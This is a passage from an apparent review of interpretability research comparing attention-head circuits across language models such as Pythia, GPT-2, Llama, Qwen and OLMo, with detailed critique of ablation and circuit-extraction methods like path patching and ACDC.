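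The ten Pythia runs on subject–verb agreement add the causal test, with a similar result. The ability appeared by step 2,000 in every run. At the end of training, the leading head had a different number in each run, as expected when numbering is arbitrary. All ten heads were in the last third of the network's 24 layers, numbered 16 to 23. Yao and colleagues note that their average depth, 83%, is close to the 81% in the 1-billion model, and suggest that the late placement may not be a coincidence. Chance alone would put all ten in the last third about once in 60,000 tries. Those eight layers still leave 128 heads to search in a new run.

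Timing also seems more consistent for an ability's first appearance than for what follows. The leading head stayed the same in four runs and changed in six. Among those six, the new leader was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The 1-billion-parameter model's move from layer 15 to layer 13 would not have helped predict what a smaller run would do.

### Models from different developers

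The comparison becomes harder when the data and the architecture also differ. Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, which come from different developers, on Python and Rust code. He measured how much of each model's activity is specific to each programming construct, such as a for loop, rather than looking for matching heads.

For every construct he wrote 50 prompts that use it in its proper role and 50 that contain the same keyword elsewhere, for example in a comment or a string. He recorded which neurons were active on all prompts of each kind. If A is the set for the construct and B is the set for the bare keyword, then

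concept fraction = (neurons in A but not in B) / (neurons in A)

If 200 neurons are active for real `for` loops and 120 of them are also active for the word "for" in a comment, the concept fraction is 80/200, or 0.4. Wilam measured this for 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs in every layer of both models.

He sorts the results into what, where and how. The *what*, meaning which constructs get specific neurons, is largely the same in both models. When he ranked the constructs by concept fraction in each model, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One model's ranks account for about 40–45% of the variance in the other's.

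The concept fraction peaks later in Qwen (around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust) than in DeepSeek (layers 6–7 for both languages). Wilam gives the gap as 12–13 layers for both languages, which fits Python, but his Rust peaks are only 10–11 layers apart. Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 32, so relative depth is the fairer comparison. Qwen's peaks are about 60–70% of the way through the network, and DeepSeek's are about 20%.

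They also differ in how the number of active neurons changes from layer to layer. For six simple Python keywords, such as "import" and "break", the number spikes sharply at layers 2–3 in Qwen. DeepSeek has almost no active neurons for them until layers 10–12, after which the number rises smoothly. The cluster of Rust type and trait keywords that stood out in Qwen, with a J of 0.535, did not appear in DeepSeek.

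Wilam concludes that universality holds for content but not for how models organise the computation. The evidence about organisation is more direct. The agreement on content could instead come from the prompts, which were the same for both models. Wilam attributes much of the concept fraction to how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" and "return" are common in ordinary English, so any model that reads code has to separate their two uses. Two models could therefore rank the constructs similarly because the keywords differ in ambiguity, even if their circuits have nothing else in common.

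His causal evidence covers only Qwen on Python. Of the seven constructs with a reported ablation result, four passed clearly, two were marginal, and "break" did worse than a random set of neurons. He reports no such test for DeepSeek's peak at layers 6–7. Two models are also too few to tell whether data, architecture or chance in training caused the difference.

The differences between Wilam's two models fit the abstract of *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper on number comparison that also reports a difference between the Qwen family and others.

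### Heads at similar positions in Llama and Qwen

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this, because it reports "universal heads" at similar positions in three Llama models and two Qwen models. A third Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, had none. "Universal" here means that a head matters for many tasks, not that all models have it.

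They found the heads while searching for ones that matter for particular skills, such as mathematics or coding. Testing every head of Llama 3.1 8B separately would take 1,024 evaluations. Instead, the team switched off a different small set of heads in each of 100 or more evaluations, then fitted a regression that estimates how much each head contributes. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Some heads kept turning up for unrelated tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one of them is switched off:

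| Model (heads per layer) | Head | Mathematics | Coding | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 0.31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |
| | 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| | 1.31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (24) | 0.22 | −27.3 | −18.0 | −12.8 |
| | 0.23 | −4.1 | −19.2 | −14.2 |
| | 1.23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (32) | 0.29 | −10.2 | −24.2 | −9.3 |
| | 0.31 | −16.4 | −22.5 | −4.1 |
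| | 1.29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −23.4 |
| | 1.31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (40) | 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | −1.9 |

All of these heads are in the first two layers. They are among the last heads in their layer only in Llama, although Bair and colleagues say this is typical. Qwen's head 0.3 is near the front of a layer of 28 heads, and another model's head 0.27 is about two-thirds of the way through a layer of 40.

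Within Llama, all three heads of the 8-billion model have the same numbers as heads in the 1-billion model, so J is 3/4. If each model had its own arbitrary numbering, such a match would occur less than once in 700 tries, even allowing for the fact that heads in these models come in groups of four with shared keys and values. Meta has said that it made the 1-billion and 3-billion models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of it) and then training what was left, so the shared numbers are probably another case of shared weight history, like that of a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

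But a shared history doesn't guarantee that every important head recurs. In the two smaller Llamas, Bair and colleagues found heads that help answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge. Removing just one of them reduced accuracy on two such tests to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, but left other language abilities intact. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model.

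The Llama and Qwen results match only in the layer, possibly because damage to the first layers spreads through the whole network. Yao and colleagues saw this with MLP blocks in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Averaging the output of the first block at the subject's position raised the loss by about 0.82, while doing the same to the block in layer 5 hardly changed it. Bair and colleagues found that removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B does little harm, but they drew those heads from the whole model rather than from its first two layers. Their regression still singles out particular heads over others in the same layer, so the layer can't be the full explanation.

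It is also unclear whether the heads have the same role in both families. Removing the Qwen heads hurts mathematics and coding but lowers general test scores by only 2–5 points, compared with 13–38 points in Llama 3.1 8B. When head 1.29 is switched off, Llama 3.1 8B answers every coding problem in one test with the same prime-checking function. Head 0.31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads to do the same. They examined attention patterns only in Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence for a shared role in Qwen is the layer the heads are in and the loss of accuracy when they are removed.

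## One task in several models: identifying the indirect object

Bair and colleagues could not say whether the heads they studied have the same role in Llama and Qwen. For indirect object identification, researchers have a list of roles to look for because Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in GPT-2 small. Later studies have looked for those roles in GPT-2 medium, the Pythia models, OLMo and OLMoE. Two of these studies seem to contradict each other about whether Pythia's name movers do anything.

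### GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium is the next size up in OpenAI's series, with 24 layers of 16 heads. In a first look at this model, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads act directly on the logits, as in the small model. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, so the researchers expected the medium model's behaviour to be more complex.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the full analysis in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They gave the model 1,000 sentences, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one in all of them. They used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found the chain of roles known from the small model. Name movers in layers 14 to 19 copy "Mary" to the output. Three S-inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (listed as 13.14 in one appendix), steer the name movers away from "John". The S-inhibition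 heads depend on induction and duplicate-token heads.

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, which hurts performance. Their counterpart in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, instead attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps. Head 19.1 had the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. It also receives its signal from a mostly separate group of heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) rather than from the S-inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be able to control its two kinds of mover head separately, but they leave this to future work.

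By the definitions used here, GPT-2 medium shares GPT-2 small's motif of detecting the repeated name, suppressing attention to it and copying the other name, but not its circuit. For the circuit to be the same, matching components must have the same role, and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium helps the model, while its counterparts in GPT-2 small hurt theirs.

Merullo and colleagues then used the circuit to make a prediction about a different task. The prompt describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Path patching showed that the name movers also copy the colour. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours, so they gave the name movers no useful signal.

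If S-inhibition heads really tell name movers what to avoid, then pointing them at the two wrong colours should turn the name movers towards the right one. The team forced the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention between the wrong colours:

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

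The full intervention introduced no new mistakes. The name movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7 points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence for the connection between the two roles, because the prediction came from work on a smaller model and a different task. The intervention isn't a practical repair, since the researchers had to know the wrong answers to apply it.

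The paper also reports that the two tasks' circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 78%, meaning that 25 of the 32 heads that matter for at least one task matter for both. In the same model, a circuit for completing a date range with a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17…") had 18 components, only three of which also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. These overlaps compare two tasks within one model, where a given head number always refers to the same head, so the 78% doesn't measure how many components GPT-2 small and medium have in common.

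### Three steps in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues asked whether the algorithm stays the same across training and across model sizes. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia 160M, then defined three scores based on it and applied them to other checkpoints and to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They had therefore fixed the description before testing the larger models, as a motif claim requires. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learns the task.

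Each score covers one link in the chain. Path patching measures how much every head affects a target, and the score is the share of that effect that comes from heads with the expected role:

score = Σ |effect of heads with the expected role| / Σ |effect of all heads on the same target|

The target and the expected role change from step to step:

1. The target is the logits. The expected heads are name movers, together with copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that appeared earlier in the text. A head needs a score above 10% on a separate test of copying or copy suppression.
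2. The target is the name movers. The expected heads are S-inhibition heads. Disrupting the positional signal from such a head must lower the logit difference by way of the name movers, turn them away from "Mary" and turn them towards "John".
3. The target is the S-inhibition heads. The expected heads are induction and duplicate-token heads, which need only an above-average score on one of the two tests. The team also checked their attention patterns by hand.

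Suppose two name movers have direct effects of 2.0 and 1.0 on the logit difference, a copy-suppression head has an effect of 0.6, and the absolute values of all other heads' effects add up to 1.4. The first score is then 3.6/5.0, or 72%.

The scores were generally above 50% in all the models, and the first was above 70%. They stayed fairly level through training once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion of 300 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's performance held up because other heads took over. The S-inhibition step appeared in every model, but Pythia 160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while those of the larger models do.

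These percentages mean more when it is harder for a head to qualify. The test in step 2 is demanding, so a percentage above 50% means that heads with a well-supported role account for most of the effect. The test in step 3 is loose. If a third of all heads had above-average induction or duplicate-token scores, and effects were unrelated to those scores, the step 3 percentage would still be about 33%. The paper doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the step 3 percentage is due to chance.

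Because the formula ignores signs, the first score also can't distinguish a head that lowers "John" from one that lowers "Mary". In the example above, changing the copy-suppression head's effect from 0.6 to −0.6 would leave the score at 72%. The paper separately reports that Pythia's copy-suppression heads lower the wrong name and so help, like head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Like head 19.1, they also don't use the S-inhibition heads' signal. Tigges and colleagues suggest that both names are already likely predictions by the time these heads act, and that the heads suppress the one that has occurred more often.

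GPT-2 small is therefore the exception on this point among the models in these two studies. A researcher who treated its circuit as the standard would wrongly expect heads of this type to hurt performance in GPT-2 medium and Pythia.

Larger models also tended to have more components in their indirect-object circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of components. The team observed that more heads share the same role in larger models, so components cannot be matched one to one across sizes. The correlation is weak evidence, though, because Pythia has only six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and with six points a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Parameter count is also a rough guide to the number of heads, since Pythia 1B has only a third as many as Pythia 410M.

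All of these models share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be specific to this family and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

### Choosing heads by where they attend

Xu compared three models from different training pipelines. Pythia 1B was trained on a collection of text called the Pile, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on a newer collection of web text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only 8 of the 64 small networks in a layer, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

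The candidates for each role came from attention patterns alone. Xu ran 500 prompts through every model, with "John" first in half of them and "Mary" first in the other half, and selected four groups of heads:

- Previous-token heads give the previous token at least 100 times the attention they give to an average other position.
- Induction heads do the same for the token after an earlier match, with a threshold of 50.
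- Name movers attend, at the last word, more to "Mary" than to either "John". The score is attention to "Mary" divided by attention to whichever "John" gets more.
- S-inhibition heads give a "John" at least 10% of their attention at the last word, and at least twice as much as they give "Mary".

Xu took the top five name movers and the top five S-inhibition heads, then replaced each group's output with its average over the prompts and counted how often the model's top prediction was still the right name. The table shows the change in percentage points. The brackets give the average and standard deviation for ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

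| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice is the right name | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Right name beats the wrong one | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Without previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Without induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Without name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Without S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

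The largest loss comes from previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the three models implement the task in three different ways.

The figures in brackets don't cover the previous-token heads, the group with the largest effect, but results on other tasks partly make up for this. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads caused no loss when the model completed a date range with a later year, and a 5.8-point loss when it had to recall who lives in which city. General damage to the model therefore doesn't fully explain the 82-point loss.

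In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left the model's first choice almost unchanged, but reduced the logit difference, the measure that Wang and colleagues used, from 3.95 to 0.95. The right name went from being about 52 times as probable as the wrong one to 2.6 times as probable. By this measure, the heads account for three quarters of the model's performance. Removing S-inhibition heads therefore does serious damage in all three models, which makes them look more alike than they do on accuracy alone. Xu recommends reporting both measures for this reason.

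Two models may also use the same algorithm even if their largest losses come from removing heads at different steps. Suppose both detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. If the first has spare heads for copying and the second has spare heads for detection, removing five heads does the most damage at a different step in each. The size of a loss depends partly on how well the rest of the model can compensate.

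A real difference between the models is more likely in the early part of the chain. Pythia can't do the task without its previous-token heads, while OLMo and OLMoE do better without theirs. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads can detect the repetition without previous-token heads, and OLMo may do the same. Xu didn't test duplicate-token heads on this task, so the data can't confirm this.

### Five labels for an ablation result

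Xu sorts the results into five categories:

| Label | Criterion | Example from this task |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest loss in that model, and at least three times the loss from random heads | Previous-token heads in Pythia |
| Secondary cause | A loss of about 10 points or more, at least three times that from random heads, but another group matters more | S-inhibition heads in Pythia |
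| Correlate | Little or no loss, although the heads attend as expected | Name movers in Pythia |
| Interferer | Performance improves, also when heads are removed one at a time | None; the clear case is Pythia on the city task |
| Null | About the same effect as random heads | S-inhibition heads in OLMoE, judged by accuracy |

The labels are useful because researchers often report only that they found a circuit or did not.

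The preprint doesn't always apply its own criteria. It calls OLMo's name movers a secondary cause, but their loss is only 1.8 times the loss from random heads and within one standard deviation of it, so they should count as a null under those criteria. Correlates and nulls also overlap, since in both cases the heads have the right pattern and no clear effect. Xu notes that the interferer category is based on a single clear instance.

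A ratio is also a poor summary when the average effect of random heads is close to zero. For OLMoE's name movers, Xu reports that the chosen heads matter 34 times as much as random ones. If the random average had been −1.0 instead of −0.5, which is well within the uncertainty of ten draws, the ratio would have been about half as large. The chosen name movers in OLMoE are 3.4 standard deviations from the random average, and the S-inhibition heads are 3.9 standard deviations from it in Pythia and 2.7 in OLMo.

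The preprint claims that across all four tasks, no two of its 12 combinations of task and model share a primary cause of similar size. But its figures include an exception on the city task, where previous-token heads are the primary cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32.0 and 37.6 points.

Xu finds that in OLMoE, previous-token heads matter most on every task except the indirect-object one, and proposes that mixture-of-experts models in general build on such heads. This is a hypothesis to test on other mixture-of-experts models, since Xu studied only one and the heads' lead on the date task was only 1.4 points (6.0 against 4.6).

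### Do Pythia's name movers matter?

Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads account for over 70% of the direct effect on the logits in Pythia. Xu found that Pythia 1B does slightly better without its name movers, and suggests that earlier layers have computed the answer by the time these heads attend to it.

Both findings can be true, as they are in GPT-2 small, where backup heads make up for missing name movers. Path patching to the logits changes one head's output and keeps the other heads fixed, so backup heads can't react as they can in an ablation. Suppose a name mover adds 3.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head that normally adds nothing adds 2.8 once the name mover is gone. Path patching gives the name mover an effect of 3.0, which is its contribution in the intact model. Ablation gives it an effect of only 0.2, because the backup head replaces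 most of that contribution. By Xu's criteria, the name movers in GPT-2 small would probably count as correlates too.

Pythia shows signs of the same compensation, which researchers call self-repair. Once the S-inhibition heads were gone, removing the name movers as well caused a further drop of 20 points and turned the logit difference from positive to negative (−0.47), so the model preferred "John". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer is already settled before these layers. Xu takes the result as evidence of a second, redundant pathway through the later layers, which is closer to what Tigges and colleagues describe. But the ten heads make up about a fifth of all the heads in their layers, and the random sets in the study contain only five, so part of the damage could come from removing so many.

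The 7-point gain is weak evidence against the name movers. Removing random heads from the same layers produced an average gain of 2.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.0, so a gain of 7 is only about one standard deviation above that average. The gain also has almost nothing to do with choosing between the names. Seven points are 35 of the 500 prompts, and before the ablation Pythia ranked "John" above "Mary" on only one prompt, so some other word must have been the first choice in nearly all the prompts that improved. The same applies to the 26-point gain in OLMoE, where another word outranked both names on about 41% of prompts.

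The two studies may also have selected different heads. Tigges and colleagues chose heads that affect the logits and pass a copying test, while Xu chose them by a ratio of attention weights. A head that gives 4% of its attention to "Mary" and 0.2% to "John" has a ratio of 20, and one that gives them 60% and 15% has a ratio of 4. The first would rank higher despite giving little attention to either name. The name movers in GPT-2 small give the right name 59% of their attention on average. The highest ratio in Pythia is 19.9, for head 13.1, but the preprint doesn't report the attention weights used to calculate it.

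A high ratio doesn't show that a head copies, either. Negative name movers like those in GPT-2 small could score just as high. If a group of five contained both types, their effects would partly cancel and the group would seem unimportant. Xu found such a mixture on the city task in OLMo, where three of the five chosen heads helped, one hurt and one did nothing. Removing Pythia's name movers one at a time would show whether they are mixed too, but the preprint reports no such test.

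The S-inhibition group has a similar problem. Copy-suppression heads can attend to the second "John" from the same position as true S-inhibition heads, but they lower the logit of "John" directly instead of changing where the name movers attend. Xu's selection doesn't distinguish the two. In the account of OLMo, the heads write a signal that reduces the subject's logit, which fits copy suppression at least as well as S-inhibition. Path patching can distinguish them by showing whether a head's effect goes through the name movers or straight to the output.

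Wang and colleagues tested for self-repair in GPT-2 small by removing the name movers and repeating the path patching. They found new heads acting directly on the logits, and guessed that these backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Neither of the two later papers reports this experiment for Pythia 1B. Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason why performance held steady when head 4.6 changed its role, but the two kinds of compensation could be unrelated. Head 4.6 changed during training, when weight updates could adapt other heads to replace it, whereas backup heads take over immediately, with no change to the weights.

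Until someone runs that test, the best-supported reading is that Pythia 1B has name movers that write the answer to the output, but can solve the task without at least some of them. Xu's results are a reason not to infer a head's importance from its attention pattern, but they don't show that Pythia solves the task without name movers.

### Does GPT-2 small fail the task?

According to Xu, GPT-2 small can't identify the indirect object. It reportedly gave the right name as its first choice on 13% of prompts and preferred the right name to the wrong one on 57%, which is not much better than guessing. Xu's preprint therefore presents 1 billion parameters as the smallest size in its comparison at which models reliably solve the task.

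Published results contradict this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured 79.7%, compared with 13% in the preprint, and Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, compared with 57%. GPT-2 medium and Pythia 160M, also far below 1 billion parameters, can do the task too. Different prompts can't plausibly explain a gap between 57% and 99%, because Xu's sentences follow almost the same template as the original ones.

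The likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained on the FineWeb-10B data set with nanoGPT, an open-source training program. It has the same layers and heads as OpenAI's GPT-2 small but different weights. The data set's name suggests about 10 billion tokens, and Tigges and colleagues saw name movers emerge in Pythia only after 2 to 8 billion. A model trained on a single pass through this data might barely have started to learn the task. The 57% could therefore be a correct measurement of that model, wrongly presented as a fact about the one that Wang and colleagues studied.

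The mistake doesn't affect the measurements on the three larger models, which Xu made separately and mostly checked against random heads. But it is a reason to be more cautious about the interpretation, since this is a single-author preprint and the comparison with the original circuit is central to its argument. The two papers also describe the ablation differently, one as mean ablation and the other as setting outputs to zero.

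The study also covers only one training run of each model, as Xu acknowledges. Models that differ only in their random starting weights can need different numbers of heads for this task, as He and colleagues found, so a second Pythia 1B might have a different primary cause from the first. Three models are too few to tell whether the differences come from the data, the architecture or chance.

The preprint treats GPT-2 small as unable to do the task, so it leaves out the one model in which the name movers are already known. Applying the same attention ratio to OpenAI's weights for that model would show whether it picks out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Removing the five heads with the highest ratios would then show whether the damage is as small as in Pythia.

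## When one model yields many circuits for the same task

A circuit depends on the search that found it as well as on the model, and another search on the same model can return a different circuit. Comparisons between models, such as Xu's, usually take one circuit from each model and treat it as a fact about that model. If those circuits differ, the models may use different mechanisms, or the searches may have found different circuits for the same mechanism.

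### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation of a network can pass the field's own tests. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in more than one way. One way is to check that "a or b" and "not both" are true. Another is to check that either "a without b" or "b without a" is true.

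The team searched in two directions. They first listed the subnetworks that compute XOR without error by themselves. They found many, and several ways to read the neurons of each one as logic gates. They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both matched in several places.

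Measurement noise can't account for this, since every explanation scored perfectly. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. The problem is more serious for a claim that a circuit recurs in a second model. If each model has many valid circuits, whether the two match may depend on which ones the researcher happened to find.

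### How a pruning algorithm chooses between redundant edges

In larger networks nobody can list every subnetwork, so researchers use search algorithms. One of the best known is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works on edges, each of which carries one component's output to one later component. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint, used a version that works like this:

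1. Start with the whole network and choose an edge.
2. Replace what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted input, which lacks the information needed for the task.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
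5. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place.

(The preprint's formula compares the total divergence with τ, but its finished circuits have divergences more than a hundred times τ, so the rule in use must concern the increase.)

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it decides on one edge at a time and never revisits a decision. Suppose an induction head can get the information it needs from either of two earlier heads, through edge e₁ or e₂, and τ is 0.001. On prompts with common words, removing e₁ increases the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. It then has to keep e₂, because nothing else carries the information. On prompts with rare words, removing e₁ increases the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it and can then remove e₂ with almost no further increase. The two circuits share neither edge, although the intact model has both and works the same way on both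 kinds of prompt.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such choices affect real circuits. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and has to produce the target. Induction heads can do this whatever the words are. The team varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

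The circuits look specialised at first. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than two from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words are larger. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts right on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones. Someone who extracted one circuit per band might have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

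The repeated extractions suggest that word frequency explains little of the difference between circuits. In Pythia 1.4B, the Jaccard overlap J is 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Both values are far above the J of about 0.01 expected for random sets of the same size. But two circuits of equal size with a J of 0.385 share only 56% of their edges, even though the model, task and word frequencies are the same.

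The circuits also work on each other's prompts. On average, a circuit in Pythia 1.4B was right on 88% of prompts from its own condition and 86% from the others. The team attributes the difference between rare and common words to size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation. There, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the difference went the other way.

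Failing to find two mechanisms is informative only if the same tests can find them where they exist. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that in six of these, copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. In tests on those six, a circuit for one rule was right on only 57.7% of the other rule's prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

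| Task and model | J, same condition | J, different conditions | Accuracy lost on another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 2 points |
| Copying, Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 2 points |
| Agreement, Pythia 410M | 0.63 | 0.69 | 2 points |
| Two rules, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | 42 points |

The 0.366 for Pythia 1.4B may not indicate two mechanisms, even though it is closer to 0.211 than to 0.789, because the value for two circuits from the same band is similar, at 0.385.

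The two-rule task is an easy case because one rule uses attention heads and the other uses MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't show whether their tests would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.

### What the circuits share

If the circuits all contain one mechanism, the edges they share should reproduce most of the full circuit's accuracy. Whether they do depends on how many circuits have to share an edge. Edges found in all five conditions, which the team calls the universal core, kept 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia 160M but only 14% in Pythia 1.4B. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap, coming within a percentage point of the full circuit's accuracy.

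Redundancy explains why the universal core does so badly. In the example with e₁ and e₂, both circuits work, but their shared edges don't work alone because they include neither e₁ nor e₂. Still, the universal core includes the heads one would expect, such as all 25 heads in Pythia 1.4B with the attention pattern of an induction head.

One of the preprint's other tests is weaker than it looks. The team added the edges "specific" to one band to the universal core, and accuracy rose almost as much on the other bands as on that one (73.3 versus 75.6 points in Pythia 1.4B). They define these edges as the ones found in only one condition, but they report elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing. In all five models, however, the rise equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added every edge in that band's circuit outside the universal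 core. Many of those edges also belong to other bands' circuits, so it isn't surprising that they help on those bands. The main conclusion still holds, because whole circuits also work on other bands.

The team also replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia 410M), where the stream already contains the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how they found it.

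Small differences between bands remain possible. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The test with added edges did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappears when they set activations to zero instead. However, zeroing reduces the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant.

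The study did not cover two kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps an edge at every position in the text or at none, so it cannot show whether the bands use the same edge at different positions. The bands could also use different features inside the same component. This is realistic because, as the preprint notes, Franco and colleagues found that a name mover can keep its role while carrying different internal signals for different sentence templates.

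### Testing components or testing connections

Whether researchers notice this variation depends on how they evaluate a circuit. In an edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal activations. In a source-level evaluation, every component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them, an edge-level evaluation keeps three and a source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

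For the universal core of Pythia 1.4B, this raises the accuracy from 12% to about 97%, a gap of 85 points. In Pythia 70M, the gap is 22 points. These gaps show that a circuit can pass a source-level evaluation even when its description omits most of the connections it needs. Published circuits aren't necessarily overstated by as much, because the universal core is a deliberately incomplete set of edges.

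A source-level score is still a fair measure of whether a set of components is enough for a task, but it can't show which connections between them matter. The circuit claim requires matching connections, so studies that work with whole heads, including those by Merullo and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues, need path patching or an edge-level evaluation to support that part of it.

### When the method matters more than the task

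Circuits made of whole components vary less from prompt to prompt, but they have the opposite problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, indirect-object identification and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuit for each task consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of that task's 1,000 prompts.

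This circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components chosen for a single prompt, so the same components recur across prompts. They also recur across tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

These figures come from EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once. With a second fast method, RelP, the median coverage was 78.4% and the difference between tasks was 5.4 points. For the same task in the same model, the circuits from the two methods had an average J of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks both analysed with EAP-IG. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. If someone used EAP-IG on one model and RelP on another, much of the difference between the two circuits could come from the methods.

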